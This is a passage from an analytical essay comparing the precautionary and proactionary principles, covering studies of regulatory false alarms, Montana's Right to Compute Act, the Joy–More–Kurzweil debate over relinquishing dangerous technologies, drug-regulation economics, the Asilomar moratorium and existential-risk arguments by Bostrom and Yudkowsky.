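Finney offered no data on regulators and only remarked that they had been studied a lot. His account is plausible for drug approval, where one official signs and the victims are easy to identify. It fits asbestos less well, because regulators let that dangerous product stay in use for decades. Companies also lobby officials, and an official who blocks an industry's main product may suffer for it. Evidence is therefore needed to settle whether regulators err mainly towards too much restriction.

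### The search for false alarms

The case studies in the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) were all "false negatives", in which people had warnings of a real danger and did nothing. The editors invited industry to submit cases of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases in preparing *The precautionary principle and false alarms* for the second volume (2013).

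They searched the literature, interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. A case counted as a false positive only if authorities had imposed a measure against a suspected risk and later science gave "high confidence" (at least 67% on a scale borrowed from climate research) that the risk wasn't there. To judge this, they consulted international scientific panels first, then national reviews, then journals.

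Only four of the 88 qualified:

- the US government's decision in 1971 to have farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did not return
- the 1976 campaign to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu
- the 1977 warning label on the sweetener saccharin
- American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs

About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, which had damaged sensitive forests in the eastern United States. The science was still unsettled for another third. The rest included alarms that led to no regulation, such as the supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism, and cases where critics had considered only part of the danger.

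This seriously weakens a common style of argument, which More used when he brought up Alar and chlorine. Lists of regulatory follies evidently include many cases that don't belong on them. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but their method can't support that. They didn't sample precautionary decisions and check how many were mistaken. They also didn't search for false negatives in the same way, since the agency's editors had picked those as case studies. Four out of 88 is the share of complaints that survived their test, and it doesn't show what share of regulations were wrong.

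Their definition also puts the burden of proof on the critics. Unsettled cases count as "not a false positive", although some of the activities involved may be harmless. If all the unsettled cases involved regulation and all proved harmless, the number of false positives would rise from four to about 33. In the same volume, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who wait for "very high strengths of evidence" before they accept that something causes harm. A supporter of precaution can consistently demand more evidence of safety than of danger, but a neutral reader can't use a count made on that basis to judge whether false positives or false negatives are more common.

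People would also never find out that some bans were mistaken. If a ministry permanently bans a harmless drug, doctors stop prescribing it and nobody collects the data that would show it is safe. Evidence of harm keeps accumulating while a dangerous drug is on sale, although people may be slow to recognise it.

Hansen and Tickner's definition also leaves out the error that worried More most. Banning a drug that would have killed ten people and saved 800 is a terrible decision, but they would classify the drug as a real risk. They also exclude cases where a precaution creates a new danger. Because they count only government action, they exclude cases where a company withdraws a product because of a public outcry, which is how More described the end of Alar.

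Two of the four accepted cases, the planting of more corn and the swine flu campaign, weren't restrictions. The swine flu campaign was a hurried use of a new vaccine. After twelve soldiers at Fort Dix fell ill and one died, President Ford committed $135 million, and 40 million people had the injection before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The programme caused some deaths. The government had acted early against an uncertain threat, as precaution recommends, and the harm came from the technology it used.

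### Official bodies look for a middle way

In 2010 the US presidential commission on bioethics, reporting on synthetic biology, rejected the extremes of pursuing technology without regard to safety and blocking it until every risk is known and neutralised. That position is sensible but doesn't help the ministry much, because More and the Wingspread participants would both reject those extremes and still disagree about a drug with a 1% to 40% chance of a lethal defect.

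In Europe, the challenge to precaution came mostly from business. The European Risk Forum, a think tank close to the chemical, tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, coined the term "innovation principle" in 2013. By 2018 the European Commission was describing it as a way to make sure lawmakers fully assess how new policies affect innovation. This is much milder than More's rule, because it doesn't presume that innovators are free to proceed. Its supporters usually present it as a complement to precaution.

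In *Does the precautionary principle need to be supplemented?* (2019), Switzerland's Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology divides a decision into two stages. It objects that the innovation principle weighs benefits against risks in the first stage, before anyone knows how large either is. In this stage, people know that serious harm is possible but know little about its probability. Precaution is meant to keep the harm unlikely while scientists collect data on both dangers and benefits. In the second stage, once enough is known, officials judge whether the risk is acceptable.

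Their distinction is most useful when the benefits are as uncertain as the harms. The ministry has good evidence that the heart drug would save 400 lives a year, but only a vague idea of whether it is lethal. A moral theory that forbids imposing unacceptable risks on people, whatever the benefits, can still justify waiting. The committee thinks a theory concerned only with the best overall outcome would also put avoiding the harm first. This is harder to accept, because 400 deaths a year is a bad outcome too.

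The committee's first stage also has to end at some point. The committee grants that the innovation principle "would have some justification" if evidence showed that authorities tend to remain precautionary for too long, after the risks have turned out to be acceptable. But it did not say how much evidence the company needs before the ministry must stop treating the danger as unknown, just as More did not say how much the ministry needs before it may ban the drug.

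### Laws on the right to compute

In 2025, Montana wrote something like More's burden of proof into law for computers. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the bill on 16 April, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". These resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that government can't achieve by less restrictive means, and its examples include stopping fraud and harmful deepfakes.

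The act does not mention More, and the test resembles the one American courts already use for laws that limit fundamental rights. The test is stricter than his principle in requiring officials to choose the least restrictive measure that works, but less strict in that nobody has to estimate the benefits that a restriction would prevent.

"Demonstrably" puts a burden on the government, but the act doesn't specify how likely a harm has to be. If an AI system had a 1% to 40% chance of causing a disaster, a court could find a limit necessary because the danger was so serious, or unnecessary because the state hadn't shown that the danger was real. The scope is also uncertain. The clause, as codified in *Right to compute* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), covers restrictions on computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This could mean that all such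 restrictions infringe those rights, or that the test applies only to the ones that do, in which case a company would first have to prove the infringement. The legislature's findings favour the broader reading because they apply the same test to any restriction.

The act binds only state and local government and doesn't affect federal law. It also requires some caution from anyone who uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure. They must develop a reasonable risk management policy, but the requirement begins only after the system is in use.

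The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, a 2026 article from a Michigan think tank that supports these laws, lists similar bills in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina. It reports that Montana's act requires a shutdown mechanism for AI systems, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the act. The article also quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who defended the Ohio bill with an argument similar to More's: "The government must justify restrictions, not the other way around." People who want AI developers to prove safety first would reverse that burden. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, but some New Hampshire lawmakers were trying to put the right to compute into the state constitution.

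## Why a moratorium was counted as a harm in itself

More's burden of proof makes most sense if restrictions do serious harm. If a ban on research harmed nobody, officials might as well impose it on weak evidence. The extropians thought a ban would lead to a great many deaths. They had worked out their reasons in a quarrel with Bill Joy by 2000, four years before More drafted the proactionary principle.

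### Joy's proposal

Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, insisted that he was no Luddite. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics share a danger that older technologies lacked, because their products may be able to copy themselves. An engineered germ, unlike a bomb, can go on spreading after a single accident. Joy feared the same of nanotechnology if someone built a tiny machine that could make more of itself. He also thought these technologies would be easier to misuse than nuclear weapons, since a small group would need only knowledge, not rare materials or large plants.

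Joy considered two other ways to escape the danger. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Building defences seemed no better. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would fight dangerous ones, but Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere itself. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

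Joy's model was the American decision to stop developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. He admitted that his proposal would be harder to police. Companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary markets, so inspectors would have to check commercial work on an "unprecedented scale", and people would lose some privacy.

Joy's essay is vague about what would have to stop. He called golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, "probably a good thing" if its developers took proper care, and said his main worry about genetic engineering was that someone would use it to make a plague. That suggests a narrow ban, but he never listed the experiments he wanted to end or gave a date or condition for resuming them. A moratorium is a halt for a fixed time or until some condition is met, so an argument against his open-ended proposal doesn't automatically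 count against a moratorium.

### More's and Kurzweil's replies

Max More answered within weeks in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that relinquishment could not work and was "ethically appalling". He also thought it would lead to authoritarian control, but left that argument for a separate response.

More pointed out that Joy's plan depends on six billion people agreeing to give up technologies that offer them medicine, wealth and weapons. Governments had failed to stop the spread even of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He called the chances of worldwide relinquishment "practically zero", and he thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the hateful and power-hungry. He concluded that open societies should speed up development and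 work on defences as they went.

More's ethical argument was about the people who would die during a moratorium. He wrote that he too worried about human extinction and saw it happening every day, one person at a time. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity". He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which belief in God requires little sacrifice and might avert an infinite loss. More conceded that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it required little sacrifice and drastically cut the risk of extinction, but he denied that either was true.

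He then wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, because he found "mere survival" inadequate without the free pursuit of knowledge and progress. Evidence about laboratories or treaties is not relevant to that judgement. The judgement also seems at odds with his concern for the sick, since a cancer patient who wants a cure doesn't usually want it if it makes everybody more likely to die.

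In the press release *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, More (2000) told reporters that Joy "would have us give up our future" by rejecting genetic engineering and other technologies. That claim is hard to reconcile with what Joy wrote about golden rice. It also obscures how much More himself was prepared to give up. His essay accepts voluntary, "fine-grained" relinquishment of dangerous methods where safer ones exist, and it mentions Drexler's advice to design nanomachines that stop working unless supplied with an uncommon ingredient.

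Kurzweil, whose conversation with a philosopher in 1998 had first alarmed Joy, was even closer to Joy's position. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that the two men differed only over the "granularity" of relinquishment. He supported a Foresight Institute guideline under which nanotechnologists would not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. He also suggested banning self-replicating machines that carry their own copying instructions, so that machines would have to fetch them from a secure central server, which could block the request. But he opposed abandoning a whole field. He asked whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that society was cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might one day misuse the same methods.

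By February 2004, when Kurzweil wrote his statement for the Vital Progress Summit, he had a second opponent, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who thought people already had enough technology. McKibben compared technology to beer, saying that one or two beers are good but eight are a mistake. Kurzweil replied that this view ignores how much people still suffer.

He argued against Joy that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it follows from a trend towards miniaturisation in all of technology. Abandoning it would drive it underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have all the expertise. He complained that advocates of relinquishment describe future dangers as if they would strike "today's unprepared world", when defences will have improved too. If someone released self-replicating nanobots ("gray goo"), others would have police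 nanobots ("blue goo"). He cited computer viruses as evidence. Programmers had largely controlled them because the necessary knowledge circulated widely, and he thought restricting that knowledge would have slowed the programmers down. He also argued that nobody could stop the new technologies without "adopting a totalitarian system".

### What each harm assumes

Between them, More and Kurzweil claimed that a moratorium causes five harms: society loses the benefits of the research, leaves natural dangers in place, stops learning from trials, goes without defences while others work in secret, and has to coerce people to enforce the ban. Each claim depends on an assumption that may be false.

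A halt costs lives through lost benefits only if the research would have saved them. Suppose a treatment would save N people a year, a halt delays it by d years, and the research has a probability q of succeeding. The expected loss is then

q × N × d

If a treatment would save 100,000 people a year and has an even chance of success, a three-year delay means an expected loss of 150,000 lives. A cure for ageing would save far more people each year, but the expected loss could still be small if its chance of success is close to zero. The delay can be shorter than the moratorium if researchers spend the time on other work they would have had to do anyway, or longer if a team breaks up and its members find other jobs.

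More complained that people treat a world without a new technology as if it were safe. One of his rules was that decision-makers should treat natural and technological risks on the same basis. The economics website Econlib (2007) listed this rule among the best parts of his principle and praised his grasp of opportunity cost, the benefit lost by not taking an alternative. The rule corrects a real mistake, since a child's death from malaria matters as much as one from a bad vaccine. But it supports using the vaccine only if the vaccine prevents more deaths than it causes and no existing remedy would do as well. It's also easy to count the same malaria death twice, once as a lost benefit of the vaccine and again as a natural danger that a ban left in place.

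The claim about learning depends on what the halt forbids. The health ministry's scientists would have kept testing the heart drug during its two-year ban on sales. If the ministry had also banned the tests, it might have learned nothing in that time. To learn from mistakes, people also have to notice and survive them. Computer viruses, for example, gave programmers many small disasters to learn from.

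Lost defences are the larger harm only if defenders gain more from open research than attackers do. Joy doubted this, because he thought destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create than constructive ones. Kurzweil's example of computer viruses is some evidence on the other side. In *Promise and Peril* he put the damage from viruses at much less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit people get from computers and networks, though he didn't show how he got the figure. He answered the objection that viruses seldom kill anyone by arguing that the world would respond far more vigorously to something lethal. It probably would, but it would have to respond in time, and Drexler had warned that tough artificial bacteria could reduce the biosphere to dust in days.

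Kurzweil's fear of underground research is hard to reconcile with his view, in the same article, that the parts of modern technology depend on one another. He quotes Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and agrees with him that advanced medicine needs chemistry, physics, computing and a rich society. If so, terrorists in hiding could hardly carry on a forbidden field "unimpeded", because they would lose suppliers, trained colleagues and published results. The worry is serious for engineered germs, which Kurzweil thought a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make, but much less so for nanobots, which the world's open laboratories had not managed to build.

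More called enforced relinquishment a "frightening dystopia", and Kurzweil mentioned the threat of totalitarianism in only a single clause. They may be right if a ban has to reach every small laboratory. A government needs much less force if the work depends on a few expensive plants or on public grants that a funder can withhold. Kurzweil's own plan included oversight by regulators and "computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement organizations", so he and Joy both expected people to give up some privacy.

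### Can a ban be both useless and ruinous?

More said that relinquishment would fail and also that it would deprive billions of people of cures. At face value these claims conflict. A ban would deprive patients of cures only if some people obeyed it, and if everyone did, it would also remove the danger.

Both claims can be true only if the ban stops useful work but not dangerous work, which is roughly what More believed. Suppose ten laboratories are engineering viruses, nine to make vaccines and one to make a weapon. If only the nine obey a ban, the public loses the vaccines and still faces the weapon, with fewer defences. This is quite plausible in medicine, because a company needs trials, clinics and customers to sell a treatment, whereas someone making a weapon can work in secret.

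But Joy worried about accidents as well as attacks, and even well-meaning laboratories have accidents. If ten laboratories are equally likely to let a virus escape, a ban that nine obey removes 90% of that danger. More's objection is therefore much stronger against a ban meant to prevent attacks than against one meant to prevent accidents.

The ban on biological weapons, which Joy cited as a precedent, gives More some support. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. But the United States gave up the weapons and kept its research on vaccines and treatments, so it lost few of the benefits More was worried about.

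### American drugs after 1962

Economists have tried to measure how much harm restrictions do in practice by studying drug regulation, which has a long record. Before 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration could keep a new drug off the market if its maker hadn't shown that it was safe. That year, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress also required proof that a drug works, removed the time limit on the agency's decisions, and gave the agency control over clinical trials.

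Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall was due to the law, he modeled the number of new drugs from 1948 to 1962 using the size of the prescription market and spending on doctors. He then used the model to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced after 1962 without the law. It predicted about 41 a year, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 to the new requirements.

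Peltzman checked whether the missing drugs would have been useful, since losing useless ones would have done little harm. He reasoned that if patients and doctors had been falling for useless drugs before 1962, they would have given them up after a few years' experience. But new compounds introduced from 1960 to 1962 had on average 8.3% of their markets after one year and the same share after four. He concluded that consumers were losing benefits worth $300 million to $400 million a year, much more than they saved by avoiding bad drugs, and that the overall effect resembled a tax of 5% to 10% on their drug purchases.

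These figures measure the value of drugs to buyers, not lives. Peltzman left drug safety out of the paper and warned that his method was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, which matter most in an argument about moratoria. One of his checks is also less favourable to him than he thought. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he classed 16 of 80 drugs (20%) from 1960 to 1962 as possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 (about 10%) from 1964 to 1970. Peltzman didn't accept this as a real improvement because there was roughly a 7% chance of so large a difference arising by luck. That's a reason for doubt, but hardly evidence that the law made no difference to quality. However, he calculated that the money wasted on such drugs was too small to change his conclusion.

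Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, raised the more serious problem that Peltzman's model covered only the demand for drugs, so it could not separate the law's effects from those of other changes. Chemists might have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s, thalidomide might have frightened companies and doctors, and better safety science might have made testing more expensive even without the law.

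Grabowski and his colleagues used Britain as a comparison. British companies faced the same scientific difficulties, but they didn't have to prove formally that their drugs worked until 1971. The researchers counted the new drugs each country discovered per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number fell almost sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain, so the American decline was about twice as steep. In a fuller statistical analysis, they estimated that the 1962 law multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 2.3.

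On this evidence the law slowed innovation a good deal, but Peltzman was wrong to blame it for the whole decline. The British comparison may understate the law's effect, because British companies that wanted to sell in America had to satisfy American regulators too. Another weakness is that only two years of the British figures come from before 1962.

In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) argued that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" for both health and the economy. He also pointed out that delay can do harm because many people waiting for an approved treatment turn to unapproved ones that may be unsafe or useless. This is good evidence for speed in an emergency, but not for skipping trials, since the vaccine makers still tested their products on tens of thousands of volunteers before the authorities allowed their sale.

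### Japan's reactors and Golden Rice

A study of Japan gives more direct evidence of the deaths that More had in mind. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the country's nuclear power stations shut down, utilities burned more fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that the higher prices led people to use less electricity and, as a result, more people died in very cold weather. They estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself.

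In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Neidell and colleagues put deaths from the evacuation at 1,232 and projected another 130 from radiation, for a total of 1,362. If their estimates for the places they studied held for all of Japan, deaths from higher prices would pass that total within four years, which implies an average of more than 340 a year.

The comparison doesn't show that the shutdown was a mistake. Closing reactors in other parts of Japan could only prevent future accidents, so the government needed to weigh the deaths from cold against those that another accident might have caused, which the study doesn't estimate. Smoke from the extra fossil fuel would also count against the shutdown. About nine in ten of the deaths attributed to the accident in the comparison came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. When the study appeared in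 a journal, as *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), its title no longer mentioned the precautionary principle.

Golden Rice is closer to the proactionary principle's usual subject because it was a new product awaiting approval. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that the delay in approving it led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years in India over a decade. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Human Toll of Anti-GMO Hysteria* explains that this measure includes blindness and other disabilities as well as early deaths, so the figure is not a count of lives lost.

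Wesseler and Zilberman used a real-option model, which treats approval as a decision that is hard to reverse. Officials who wait can decide later, when they know more, so some delay can be reasonable even if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. The reconstruction of More's test given earlier doesn't account for this value of waiting. Wesseler and Zilberman calculated that the costs of approval must have seemed to officials to be at least $199 million a year for ten years of waiting to make sense. This figure measures how much weight the opposition carried and doesn't show that the rice would have done that much damage.

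The figure of 1.4 million is also a projection, because Indian farmers were not growing the rice. It assumes that farmers would have planted it, families would have eaten it, and it would have worked. The Breakthrough Institute's article says the rice was ready except for approval and counts the losses from 2002, but the rice's developers didn't publish a version with far more beta-carotene, the source of the vitamin, until 2005. If breeders needed more time anyway, the opposition is responsible for less of the delay. Even a tenth of the estimated loss would be terrible, and Joy himself was inclined to support the crop.

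### A halt that ended in rules

Biologists had meanwhile tried a moratorium of their own. By the early 1970s they could join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, and some worried about giving a common gut bacterium genes from a tumour virus. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including adding new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes to bacteria that didn't naturally carry them, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

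The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead under precautions that matched the estimated danger. For the riskier experiments, these included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

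Several of the alleged harms hardly arose. Enforcing the moratorium didn't require a police state, because few laboratories could do the work and most of them depended on public grants and their colleagues' good opinion. Researchers kept learning from the experiments the letter allowed. The benefits also came soon. Scientists used the method to make human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* lists human insulin among the achievements of biotechnology.

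The moratorium did some harm. The guidelines slowed some research for years, and James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to regret it. The absence of an epidemic does not show that the halt prevented one, since the forbidden experiments might have been harmless. But the episode does show that a short, specific halt, with a meeting planned for its end, can avoid most of what More and Kurzweil predicted for Joy's proposal. The halt was also close to the fine-grained relinquishment they both accepted.

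### Technologies nobody has built

The losses in these cases are measurable, at least roughly, because people knew what they were giving up. Japan's reactors had been producing electricity for decades. Economists could compare American drugs after 1962 with earlier ones and with British ones. Golden Rice existed as a plant, and doctors knew what vitamin A deficiency does to children. Researchers could reasonably estimate N in the formula above, and often q.

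Officials can learn from the record of drug approval that delay does harm, but with no working nanomachine to study, they can't use that record to estimate how many people one would save, or whether anyone will ever build one. The record is equally little help in judging the technology's danger. Joy was afraid of something that nobody could withdraw, while the worst outcome in the drug case was a bad medicine that doctors could stop using.

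Forecasts are less reliable evidence than a record of what happened. In 2000 Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, which build things atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years. In 2004 Kurzweil expected that in about two decades nanotechnology would be everywhere, and nanobots in the body would destroy germs and reverse ageing. By October 2026 nobody had built such assemblers or nanobots. A ban on self-replicating nanomachines in 2000 would therefore have denied patients almost none of the benefits Kurzweil described and prevented none of the disasters Joy feared.

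A ban on nanotechnology as a whole could have done far more harm. The mRNA vaccines that people received from late 2020 enter cells inside fat particles about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. Neither Joy's essay nor Kurzweil's replies mention such particles, so nobody weighing a broad ban based on that debate would have counted the people those vaccines saved.

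## Learning from mistakes, and mistakes that cannot be repaired

Nobody arguing with Joy in 2000 foresaw mRNA vaccines. More's answer to that kind of ignorance was that if people can't predict what a technology will do, they can try it, see what goes wrong and fix it. In his 2004 draft, he recommends "learning by acting" as well as anticipating, and warns that people who halt a technology lose the chance to learn from "diverse experiments".

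His preference for compensation and repair over prohibition also depends on recovery being possible, as does his discount for adaptation (the *a* in the reconstruction of his test). All of this rested on his confidence in humanity's "evolving ability to adapt to and remedy any undesirable side-effects".

People can repair a mistake only if they notice it, work out the cause and still have the time and means to act. Chlorofluorocarbons are a fairly encouraging case. Refrigerator makers adopted these gases around 1930 because the older ones were poisonous or flammable. Chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy ozone, researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut production in 1987. But the gases stay in the air for decades, and scientists don't expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level until about 2066, almost eighty years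 after that agreement.

Compensation works for a narrower range of harms. A company can pay a thousand bereaved families, but it would go bankrupt long before it had paid a hundred million. If its directors know that bankruptcy limits what the company will have to pay, they have less reason to be careful about the largest harms.

### More's order of priorities

In his draft of 8 November 2005, Max More wrote that officials should deal with immediate threats before distant ones, proven threats before hypothetical ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible or persistent effects before transient ones. He had argued in 2004 that money and effort spent on hypothetical dangers are no longer available for real ones.

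Ranking threats by immediacy, proof or certainty usually puts the same one first, since a danger that is already hurting people is easy to prove. Ranking them by irreversibility often puts a different one first. Suppose a town can afford to deal with only one of two leaks. A leak at the plant will kill 20 people this year and then stop, because the plant is closing. A chemical leaking from the landfill has a 5% chance of reaching the town's aquifer in thirty years, and if it does, it will kill ten people a year for as long as anyone drinks the water. The plant is the more immediate, proven and certain threat, but only the landfill could do permanent damage. Max More didn't say which consideration should take priority.

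More may have expected the arithmetic to settle it, because he told officials to "prefer the measure with the highest expectation value" by favouring certain threats and irreversible ones. But expected value already includes probability, so an official who calculates it and then gives extra priority to the more certain threat counts certainty twice. The calculation also depends on how far ahead the town looks, and More set no horizon. Once the chemical is due, the landfill has an expected toll of half a death a year (0.05 × 10), which takes forty years to reach 20. A town that plans for the next fifty years should fix the plant, and one that plans for the next hundred should fix the landfill. In *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* he added a preference for measures officials are more likely to accomplish with their resources, which gives small and familiar problems another advantage.

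The word "irreversible" is unclear. The deaths of the 20 people at the plant can't be undone, so in one sense that leak is irreversible too. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, pointed out that any loss is irreversible in this sense, because time runs only one way. He distinguished two meanings that are more useful. One is the value of keeping options open for an uncertain future, and the other is the loss of something distinctive or even unique. Max More didn't choose between them. The death of a patient waiting for a banned drug is also an irreversible loss, so both sides in a dispute over a ban can appeal to his rule.

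### A small chance of killing everyone

This gap in the rules matters most when the irreversible loss would be all of humanity. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years doesn't qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. A permanent world dictatorship might qualify even if it killed no one.

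Suppose a new technology has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is 8 million lives, which is 8,000 times the heart drug's expected toll before any discount. Under More's threshold of "significant probability", the ministry might never make that calculation, because it could dismiss any one-in-a-thousand danger as too unlikely. The priority rules don't help much, because the danger is distant, hypothetical and uncertain, and they give it priority only for being irreversible. The people who want a restriction bear the burden of proof, and they have no previous extinction to cite. Only the discount for adaptation works properly here. Dead people can't adapt, so *a* is zero, provided the ministry recognises what kind of danger it faces.

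Max More could have removed the threshold and compared the 8 million with the harm a restriction would do. That would be a great improvement, but people would still disagree about whose lives to count. Suppose the technology has an even chance of ending deaths from ageing, that this would save 30 million people a year, and that a one-year halt would remove the danger. The halt would then lose an expected 15 million lives, nearly twice the 8 million at stake. Someone who shares the extropians' hopes and counts only people now alive should therefore go ahead with the technology.

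In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) counts future people as well. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, it would have room for at least 10^16 lives of normal length. A 0.1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of ten trillion lives, more than any cure for ageing could save. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that going from 99% dead to 100% was much worse than going from peace to 99%, because it would also prevent the rest of human history. Readers who give no weight to people who may never exist will reject this argument, and for them the case for caution depends on how likely a cure for ageing is.

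### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected to More's draft on the extropians' mailing list on 8 November 2005, less than six hours after More posted it. He was answering Finney, who had doubted whether people can forecast well by imagining scenarios, and he began by agreeing with him.

He added another bias, which he called "defensibility". He argued that people perform cost-benefit analyses to avoid anxiety about a catastrophe, or blame if one happens, but that avoiding the catastrophe itself is much harder. He said he learned this after writing a careful analysis of risks and benefits for a document on friendly AI, when he realised that nature would have killed him anyway. Anyone can perform a risk analysis, he wrote, because "it requires merely that you quantify your ignorance". Avoiding the risk requires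 real knowledge, which may be arbitrarily hard to get, and survival may not even be possible. He added that people can usually fulfil their social obligations, which suggested to him that those obligations are far removed from the real world.

This is a serious criticism of More's draft, much of which is a list of obligations. An official can consult disinterested experts, appoint a devil's advocate, publish her method and still approve a technology that kills everyone. A precautionary committee can also follow every rule and still ban the wrong thing.

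Yudkowsky accepted More's case for medicines. Humanity survives 55 million deaths every year, he wrote, so people may reasonably risk fatal side effects for the lives a drug would probably save. He thought this argument "too brutal for most people to face", and quoted George Orwell on politicians who use vague language because defending their actions honestly would hurt them. He wrote that an honest supporter of the proactionary principle has to accept that it will sometimes kill a few thousand people "loudly, visibly, in full public view". He claimed that the precautionary principle kills many more people, "but silently", though he gave no figures. Peltzman's study of American drugs didn't count lives, so Yudkowsky conceded more than the evidence required.

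He then compared humanity to a person who doesn't age but can still die in an accident. Such a person lives only until one of life's many dangers kills him. Humanity has lasted this long, Yudkowsky argued, only because it has never faced a significant, recurring danger of extinction. Once it does, it will eventually die out unless the period of vulnerability is "bounded, and small". People must therefore prevent every existential disaster, and he wrote that More's principle doesn't prepare them to do so. He called it "the creed of someone who can never really be hurt", as humanity can never really be hurt by the mistaken approval of a drug.

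He offered no rule to replace it. More's March 2008 text, published more than two years later, still includes the test of "significant probability and severity".

### A hundred gambles

Arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's distinction. Suppose companies release a hundred medicines, and each has an independent 1% chance of killing 1,000 people. On average, the medicines would kill 100 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1,000 people, and the chance of at least 5,000 deaths is only about 1 in 300. If the medicines save many more than 1,000 people, releasing them is a good policy. Doctors may also learn enough from one disaster to prevent the next.

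Now suppose that humanity takes a hundred independent gambles, each with a 1% chance of extinction. The chance of surviving all of them is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The chance that none of the hundred medicines goes wrong is also 37%. In the other 63% of cases, the companies have killed some of their customers but can change their methods, which the gamblers cannot do because they are extinct.

The sum assumes that the risk stays the same. If the first gamble instead carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving them all is about 98%. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticizes a related model of Bostrom's, in which humanity draws new technologies like balls from an urn, for assuming that the draws are independent. Under that assumption, no technology can reduce the danger from later ones, yet a fast way to make vaccines might reduce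 the danger from engineered germs. So the arithmetic is a good argument against taking 1% gambles indefinitely, but it doesn't rule out a single gamble that makes later ones safer. Yudkowsky had allowed for this when he wrote that the period of vulnerability must be short.

### Bostrom against trial and error

In 2002, Bostrom had already rejected trial and error for existential risks. He wrote that they leave "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people can't wait to see what happens and then limit the damage. He recommended a "proactive approach" two years before More proposed the proactionary principle, but he meant that people should foresee new threats, act decisively to prevent them and bear the moral and economic costs. In an extreme case, where one country's reckless nanotechnology threatened to destroy the biosphere, he thought other countries might have to attack it first.

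He also warned against relying on instincts and institutions that people developed by surviving epidemics, wars and industrial accidents, since nobody has any experience with extinction.

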